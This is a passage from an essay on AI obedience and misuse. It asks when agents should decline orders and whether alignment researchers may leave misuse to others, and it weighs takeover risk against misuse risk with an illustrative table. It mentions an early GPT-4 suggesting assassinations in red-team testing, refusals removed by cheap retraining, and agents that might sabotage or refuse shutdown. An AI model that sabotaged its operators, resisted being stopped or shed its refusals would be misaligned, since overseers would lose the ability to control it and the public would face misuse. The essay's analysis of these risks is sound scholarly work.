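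This is a good argument when the instructions are explicit, but much weaker when the owner says only "put her out of business", or sets a dial to profit. So it supports designs that make people state what they want, and perhaps agents that ask before doing anything drastic. It also depends on somebody keeping the records, which criminals will try to avoid.

Disobedience also has dangers. An agent that can refuse a bad order might also refuse a good one, including an order to stop. Hernandez Delgado discusses tests in which models acted harmfully against their stated aims. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks alignment should aim at "robust reasonable compliance", though he argues for obedience mainly in the debate over alignment research.

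But the dangers of disobedience come mostly from agents that act against the people directing them, so they are a strong objection to an agent that sabotages and only a weak one to an agent that declines. A clerk who won't stamp a deportation order leaves his superior free to stamp it, whereas a clerk who burns the files takes over a decision that isn't his. An agent that declines a task, says so and then does nothing more is like the first clerk, and it need not resist being switched off or retrained. Mistaken refusals still do harm, especially if every copy of a model makes the same mistake during an emergency.

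Institutions could also keep the agents obedient and rely on people to refuse, by requiring human approval for important actions. An army might let AI systems plan a strike but require two officers to authorize it. This preserves human judgment without asking a company to decide what soldiers may do. It works best for a small number of serious decisions. If agents propose 2,000 actions a day and one official has eight hours to review them, she has about 14 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly everything.

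Approval also fails if the person directing the agents chooses who gives it. The restaurant owner would approve his own plan, and an aspiring dictator would appoint loyal approvers, of whom he would need far fewer than the soldiers and clerks he had replaced. So human approval is a good safeguard where the approvers are independent, as judges who issue search warrants are supposed to be. It does very little to prevent misuse by private customers, who answer to nobody.

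### Generality, agency or obedience?

The restaurant owner's agent is general-purpose, acts on its own, and obeys. We can see which of these features makes it worse than a knife by removing them one at a time.

An agent without generality can do only one thing, such as manage restaurants' online reviews, but it can still plan and run a campaign of two hundred false reviews while the owner sleeps. The rival loses less than she would to a general agent that also forged a complaint to the health inspector, but the objection to the agent is otherwise unchanged. The same is true of more dangerous agents. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who orders a specialized team of military AI agents to assassinate an election opponent. The team's inability to do unrelated tasks wouldn't reassure anyone.

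A chatbot without agency will write anything its owner asks for, but it can't act. It can write fake reviews, but he has to open the accounts, post the reviews and keep the details consistent. He may need help from other people, who might refuse. This removes much of the objection but not all of it, because a system that only answers questions can still do great harm if a poisoner lacks just one dangerous piece of knowledge.

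If the agent is not obedient, it is as capable as before but refuses to ruin the rival. The owner has to do it himself, buy a worse agent, or find a helper. If the agent reliably refuses, the complaint that it gives him an accomplice without a conscience almost entirely disappears, though he may still worry about what else it might refuse to do.

The argument depends on agency and obedience together. Obedience alone can't be enough, because a knife can't refuse its user either. It becomes a problem when the thing that obeys can replace a person who might have refused. Generality adds to the problem indirectly, by increasing the number of people one kind of agent can replace. A coup needs pilots, clerks, engineers and propagandists, and a leader with one general agent doesn't need a different product for each job.

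Designers lose less business by limiting an agent's obedience than by limiting its agency. Customers buy agents because agents do the work, so a company that removes agency gives up most of what it sells. The company can make an agent decline to help with extortion or a coup and lose very few honest customers, provided that it can tell those requests from innocent ones.

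## May alignment researchers build obedient AI and leave misuse to others?

A company that wants its AI agent to refuse to help with extortion first needs an agent that does what the company wants. Alignment researchers work on building such agents. Some treat this as a purely technical problem and leave decisions about how people should use AI to companies, customers and governments. If this division of labor is sound, a researcher may make very general AI reliably obedient without having to do anything about its misuse.

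### Obedience as a technical problem

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this "intent alignment" in a podcast interview (Filan 2021).

Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as she can to help. If she buys her employer apples because she thinks he likes them, when he would rather have oranges, she has made a mistake but is still aligned with him. The definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, not how much it knows or how good it is at its job. It also does not require the operator's wishes to be good, so an assistant who forges invoices to help a dishonest employer is aligned with him too.

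Christiano accepted that a broader definition would be defensible. He preferred the narrow one because a broader one would include many problems that he considered much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques. These are good reasons for dividing up research, but they don't show that anyone is working on the problems left out.

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (2022), Paul Christiano worried that companies would use alignment methods to make their chatbots extremely cautious, and that frustrated users would turn against alignment. If the research succeeds, he wrote, developers will be able to choose whether their systems produce sexual content or comment on politics, customers will choose among developers, and legislators will decide what to restrict. He had personal views about these choices, but did not consider it his business as an alignment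 researcher to push for any of them.

Christiano made one exception. He held that developers should not build or deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone, and he promised to campaign against their doing so. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10 to 20 percent. He was mainly worried about AI that nobody controls, but his exception applies however the deaths come about, so it would seem to cover an AI that would help any customer spread an engineered plague. Even on his view, then, a researcher's role doesn't rule out taking a stand on how people use AI if the harm is large enough.

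Boaz Barak describes a similar technical goal in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). He would consider the problem solved if AIs followed the words and intent of their instructions and honestly reported what they had done. They would not have to love humanity or be unable to carry out harmful instructions. He expects researchers to achieve this but declines to defend that prediction in the essay.

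Barak doesn't think obedience would be enough, partly because he regards AI that can do most intellectual work as "a very general technology". The same system could develop vaccines or engineer viruses, and check software for flaws or find flaws to exploit. He thinks the world could cope with some bad AIs, but only if most of the computing power in use runs AIs that obey responsible people and society gives defenders an advantage over attackers.

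He also worries about "overly obedient AI". He doesn't expect governments to deploy an AI that would leak evidence of illegal spying, as Edward Snowden did, or disobey, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. His remedies include human approval of high-stakes decisions and government AIs that put the law first. He wants companies to postpone applications that would help attackers more than defenders.

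Neither Christiano nor Barak says that misuse doesn't matter. Christiano leaves most decisions about use to other people, while Barak asks developers to help make them. The question is whether a researcher may work only on making AI obedient and assume that others will deal with its misuse.

### Does an aligned AI serve whoever operates it?

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that making AI obedient may reduce one catastrophic risk but increase another. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a future AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI with its own goals might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. If the AGI obeys a few people, those people might use it to take power.

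The philosopher Simon Friederich had described the second danger in 2023. He argued, in a passage Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote, that a fully aligned AGI will by definition serve its operators' wishes, good or bad. Anyone with a near-monopoly on such a system might have far more power than any present technology can give. Friederich concluded that democracies should prefer AI that no operator fully controls and that works more like an independent institution, such as a constitutional court.

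Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a definition can't establish this, because alignment is always alignment with somebody. An AI's "alignment target" is their term for the people whose goals it is supposed to serve. An AI aligned only with the restaurant owner has no reason to avoid ruining his rival, but it does if its target also includes her. If the target is everyone whose interests count morally, the AI has a reason not to ignore any of them.

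This reply is conceptually correct but hard to act on. People want incompatible things, so somebody has to decide how the AI weighs them, and that person has some of the power that the wide target was supposed to spread. In the discussion below his 2022 post, Christiano also said he did not find it plausible that people could have the technology to make AI pursue humanity's overall values but not the values of a smaller group. Another participant answered that a small group's values might not be well defined, and that politics might rule out narrower uses once an AI for everyone existed.

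Christiano's doubt seems justified for present training methods, which work with whatever goals the trainers supply. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) calls these methods "purpose-agnostic tools" for that reason. So even if one developer aligns an AI with everyone, somebody else can use the same method to align another AI with a dictator.

The effect of alignment on misuse also depends on whether the AI's goals change when people's goals do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI statically aligned if its goals match the current goals of whoever it is aligned with, and dynamically aligned if they continue to match when those goals change. Suppose a president who wants fair elections has an AI that shares this goal, and he later decides to rig one. A dynamically aligned AI would help him rig it, while a statically aligned AI would still try to keep it fair.

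Static alignment makes long, complicated misuse harder, because the operator can't rely on the AI to go along with each new step. But the AI also won't follow him when he changes his mind for a good reason, such as learning that his original instructions will hurt people. It then becomes misaligned, which brings back the danger that alignment was supposed to remove. A designer could instead fix a few limits, such as a refusal to rig elections, and let the operator change everything else. This would work only if the designer chose the right limits and nobody could retrain the AI to drop them.

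### Do current methods make misuse easier?

Many alignment methods use ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers people prefer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this makes a model more useful to everyone, including criminals. A poisoner, for example, would get less help from a model that rambles and invents facts. Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove them for little money while keeping the model helpful.

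Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) give an example in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only later trained it to avoid harm. When an outside tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the early version suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but the example shows that training a model to serve its user can make it more dangerous until somebody adds limits.

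The people who develop a model have more direct ways to misuse these methods. They can retrain a safe model to serve themselves, or a government can force them to retrain it. In 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, replacing much of the work of human raters. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, Bai and colleagues acknowledged a risk of this kind, writing that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems" because it lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend.

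Ball and Hackemann argue that such misuse has already begun. They report that China's internet regulator requires AI companies to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions, and to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 that the models must refuse to answer. About half of the second set concerns political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Some Chinese chatbots won't discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The kind of training that makes a model refuse such topics can also stop it from explaining how to build a bomb.

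Because people disagree about where harmful speech begins, Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse only if it violates internationally recognized human rights, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge what those people did. Suppressing the facts of a massacre easily meets the first test. But their examples don't show how much alignment research contributed to the misuse. China censored newspapers and search engines long before chatbots existed, and one step in censoring its chatbots is to filter training data by keyword, which needs no advanced research.

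The same gap affects the argument about catastrophes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a method can fail to prevent misuse without making misuse more likely. They cite two studies in which people planning a mock biological attack did not do significantly better with a language model and the internet than with the internet alone. They also cite evidence from AI companies in 2025 that models were becoming more useful for such work. None of this evidence isolates the effect of alignment, because that would require giving some planners a model before alignment training and others the same model afterward.

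Christiano argued that developers without good alignment methods can still change an AI's behavior in cruder ways. If so, better methods help a misuser only to the extent that precise control is more useful than crude control. That advantage is probably small for a fraudster who wants one letter, and large for a conspirator who needs agents to stick to a six-month plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the question necessarily speculative, but think it likely that some influential alignment methods raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

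They think research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behavior stable when users try to trick it, may be an exception because it does not give the model new goals. This seems right for a model with good goals. But a government could also use such research to make it harder for citizens to get a propaganda chatbot to depart from its script.

### When is the trade worth making?

A method can increase the risk of misuse and still be worth developing. The following example uses invented numbers and covers only two catastrophes, an AI takeover and a catastrophic misuse of AI. We assume that at most one of them happens, so that we can add their chances.

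Suppose that without alignment research, the risk of takeover is 20 percent and the risk of catastrophic misuse is 2 percent, for a total of 22 percent. Suppose also that alignment research cuts the risk of takeover to 5 percent and changes the risk of misuse to *m*. The new total is 5 percent plus *m*, which is below 22 percent as long as *m* is below 17 percent.

| Situation | Takeover | Misuse | Total |
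|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment research | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| Alignment research, moderate rise in misuse | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Alignment research, break-even rise in misuse | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Alignment research with precautions against misuse | 5% | 4% | 9% |

Assuming that only one catastrophe can happen makes little difference here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that misuse and misalignment are distinct but can coexist. A dictator's AI might help him seize a country and then escape his control. If the two risks are independent, the break-even point is about 17.5 percent instead of 17.

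Two other assumptions in the sum matter more. One is that misuse and takeover would be equally bad. If misuse would be half as bad as takeover, its risk could rise to 32 percent before the research did more harm than good, but if it would be twice as bad, the limit is 9.5 percent. Christiano had little sympathy for the view that it would be better for everyone to lose power than for some people to keep it, and thought its supporters should argue for it directly.

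The sum also leaves out how long each risk lasts. Friederich observed that the danger from misalignment falls once people know how to align AI, whereas the danger of misuse lasts as long as somebody controls a powerful aligned system. A 1 percent annual risk of catastrophic misuse adds up to more than 17 percent over 19 years, which is nearly as large as a 20 percent risk of takeover.

Suppose the research is worthwhile and the risk of misuse rises to 10 percent, as in the table's second row. Researchers have lowered the total risk by 7 points, which may fully justify their work. If precautions requiring modest effort could then cut the risk of misuse from 10 percent to 4 percent, somebody should still take them. The first reduction doesn't excuse forgoing the second, just as saving a patient's life doesn't excuse a surgeon from counting the sponges before closing the wound.

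Alignment research can do good overall even if some projects do harm. A paper that lowers the risk of takeover by 0.01 points and raises the risk of misuse by 0.03 points makes things worse. Someone choosing between two projects needs to know the effect of each, which she can't work out from the field's average.

### Why specialists might leave misuse alone

Fighting misuse takes different skills from making an AI honest. A mathematician trying to detect when an AI is lying may know nothing about payment fraud or export controls, and may do more good by staying with her subject. Christiano gave another reason to keep the goals separate when he answered critics of his 2022 post. He said that people judge research badly if they misunderstand its purpose, so he wanted to be clear about the purpose of his own.

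Some precautions against misuse may even conflict with precautions against takeover. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes researchers who want AI to behave judiciously in society from those who mainly want to prevent a takeover. The second group may object to measures that make AI more competent, because greater competence would make a takeover possible. For example, an AI needs a good understanding of people to tell a locksmith from a burglar by how each asks for help, and a researcher focused on takeover might not want it to have that understanding. Such conflicts are a reason for specialists to work on each risk and to talk to each other.

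Misalignment may also be the more dangerous problem. If a person misuses AI, other people can still resist him, sue him or cut off his computers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that society could do little about a sudden takeover by a sufficiently powerful AI, while misuse depends much more on who has access, what they want and who is watching them. This suggests that institutions can handle misuse better than misalignment, so technical researchers, who are scarce, should work on misalignment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is also unclear whether existing research on misalignment will be enough as AI systems become more capable.

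The defenders' best argument is that nearly every safeguard inside a model depends on obedience. If a company can't make its AI follow instructions, it can't make the AI refuse to help a burglar either. Guest and colleagues note that the more closely a chatbot follows its developer's intentions, the more likely it is to reject requests that the developer considers misuse. The GPT-4 model that suggested assassinations became a product after OpenAI trained it further to make it less harmful. Christiano similarly said that leaving everyone unable to control AI would not be a helpful way to prevent bad uses of it.

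This argument supports obedience to the developer more than obedience to the customer. A safeguard against a fraudster works only if the developer can overrule them, and it doesn't help if the developer is the one doing wrong. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the AI is aligned with. They still expect that public institutions can reduce this and other problems enough for work on alignment to be highly beneficial overall. Ball and Hackemann, despite their criticism, also consider the research necessary.

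### Why the critics want researchers to look further

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, wrote a reply to Christiano that he said was not an objection. He agreed that a backlash against overcautious chatbots could damage alignment research. But he thought researchers who worry about extinction should also work on present problems, including self-driving cars, AI weapons and the misuse of image generators.

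His first reason was that these harms matter in themselves. Second, solving them would provide lessons for later, because laws that give victims of fake images a remedy could help establish a legal system that slows the release of riskier AI. Third, researchers who dismiss present harms make enemies of people who should be their allies. Christiano agreed with the most important of these claims, but doubted that rules for preventing a catastrophe would look much like rules for autonomous weapons or discrimination.

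Casper gives the field good reasons to care about misuse, but he doesn't show that an individual researcher is responsible for the misuse her own methods make possible. His reasons would apply equally to a researcher whose work helped no criminals. The field could also follow his advice by having some researchers work on fake images while others study deception in future systems.

In 2024 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued that no technical advance in AI is safe "per se" and that no technical field is certain to help humanity. He thought technical researchers naturally want such a field so that they don't have to think about corporate ethics or geopolitics. An obedient AI can help its user build an unsafe one, and a truthful AI can answer the user's questions along the way. Companies also ship products and speed up their own engineers with almost any advance that makes AI better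 at doing what people want.

Critch asked researchers to think about who would receive their ideas and what those people would do with them. He was not arguing for or against any area of research, and he admitted that he had no simple way to tell which ideas were safe to advance. One reader objected that if AI takeover is a much greater danger than AI obeying the wrong people, research on obedience helps in expectation, and a researcher needn't worry about how people will apply it.

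That is the two-risk sum again, and it may well be right about the field as a whole. But a researcher who thinks about who will receive her work may find that one of two equally promising projects is much more useful to a secret police force. Critch's advice would help her choose between them without having to predict geopolitics. Another reader warned, though, that fear of misuse shouldn't become an excuse for not doing alignment research. A researcher who drops a project because somebody might misuse it may leave a larger risk in place.

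### Four conditions for leaving a task to others

Alignment researchers can judge whether to leave misuse to others in the same way that a bridge engineer can judge whether to leave traffic control to the police. The engineer can reasonably do so if the police accept the task, have the power to stop dangerous drivers, can be on duty when the bridge opens, and won't face more traffic than they can control because so many people use the bridge. If the engineer knows that any of these conditions is false, saying that traffic is someone else's job is a poor excuse.

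When ordinary customers misuse a hosted model, someone is usually responsible for dealing with it. AI companies write usage policies and close accounts, and the EU and some American states have given developers legal duties. But companies may neglect this work. The Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* reproduces the opening of a 2023 article in *Science*, which said that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. A researcher at such a company could not assume that her colleagues were handling misuse, because the company had let some of them go.

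It is less clear who has the task of preventing misuse when the company itself might misuse its AI, since its own misuse team is badly placed to investigate its chief executive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that safety tests routinely consider misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by users.

Others are less likely to have the power to stop misuse when the likely wrongdoer is a government. Christiano leaves restrictions on the use of AI to regulators and legislators. In Ball and Hackemann's Chinese example, the regulator ordered the censorship, and nobody above it had both the authority and the wish to intervene. A democratic government could use the same methods to discredit the opposition, although courts and newspapers would have a better chance of stopping it. With open-weight models, the authorities may be willing to act but unable to reach all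 the copies.

Even a capable institution may act too late. Barak stresses that the order of events matters, because a country that has already used AI to strengthen its vaccine production will be safer when somebody later uses AI to make a virus. He worries more about partial success in alignment than about total failure, because companies may deploy systems that look safe and only then discover the dangerous exceptions. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which an AI is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. The EU's delay in banning fake intimate images is bad, but a similar delay with an engineered disease could be fatal.

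Researchers can shorten this delay if they warn people early. They often know that a method works months before a legislature does, and they may be the only people who understand what it will make possible. A researcher who leaves misuse to regulators but never tells them what is coming makes their job harder for no good reason.

Alignment researchers' success can also make misuse harder for others to prevent. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the computer scientist David Krueger describes one way this could happen. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, even though it is still not trustworthy. Regulators then have many more systems to watch. Obedient AI can also weaken institutions if governments use it to replace officials who might have refused illegal orders.

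But obedient AI can strengthen defenders too. It could help a regulator search a million transactions for fraud, and Barak suggests that governments could make their AIs' instructions and messages open to public records requests. Whether obedient AI helps or hurts depends largely on who gets it first and who can inspect what it does. Guest and colleagues therefore want governments to keep malicious actors from using the large computer clusters needed to train very capable models.

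Ordinary fraud through a hosted chatbot comes close to meeting all four conditions. The hosting company has the job of preventing it, has the power to do so and can act within days, and alignment makes its work easier. Misuse by a company's leaders or by a government may meet none of the conditions. So a researcher can much more reasonably leave customers' fraud to others than ignore who will command an AI capable enough to replace an army.

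### Publishing a method, training a model and releasing it

A researcher's obligations also depend on what she does. She can publish an alignment method without training a powerful model, or train one without releasing it.

A published method can spread further than any product, and nobody can recall it. People with enough computing power can use it to align a model with any target they like. Its author can foresee the kinds of misuse but rarely the particular cases, and supplies only one of the things a misuser needs. According to Ball and Hackemann, changing a finished model through training takes access to its parameters and moderate to high computing power and expertise. Hidden instructions that steer a model during conversations need much less. So a paper on a simple way to steer chatbots may enable more people to misuse it than a paper on a training method that takes a lot of computing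 power and expertise.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask that papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method makes malicious use easier. Writing one would take an afternoon and might change which results an author emphasizes. Guest and colleagues suggest a stronger precaution, sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risks from AI. National AI safety institutes could organize the exchange. Secrecy keeps safety methods from independent researchers and smaller companies that would have used them well, but it makes sense for the few results that would help attackers much more than defenders.

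Researchers can also choose what to work on. Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to fund the alignment projects that reduce large risks the most relative to how much more useful they make AI. AI companies already have reason to pay for research that makes their products more useful. A university researcher could apply the same test to her own projects.

Unlike publishing a method, training a model requires choosing an alignment target. A researcher who trains a model to obey any user in everything can't say that she only developed a neutral technique. She may have a good reason to train such a model in a laboratory, for instance to study how later training removes dangerous behavior, but then she has to keep other people from obtaining it. A researcher who trains a chatbot for a censor and reads the list of forbidden topics knows what her work is for, like the craftsman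 whose customer has announced that he will break the sabbatical law.

How a developer releases a model determines who can give it orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think giving everyone access to a model's parameters is the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, though they also see benefits in open models. A company that hosts its model can still add filters, or it can hold back a release until the filters improve, as Anthropic did in 2026.

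The executives who decide to release a model bear more responsibility for that decision than the researchers do, but they often rely on the researchers' word that the model is safe. An alignment researcher who has tested only whether a model follows instructions should tell them that she has not tested what happens when the instructions are harmful. If she knows that a few hours of retraining can remove the model's refusals, she should tell them that too before they publish the parameters.
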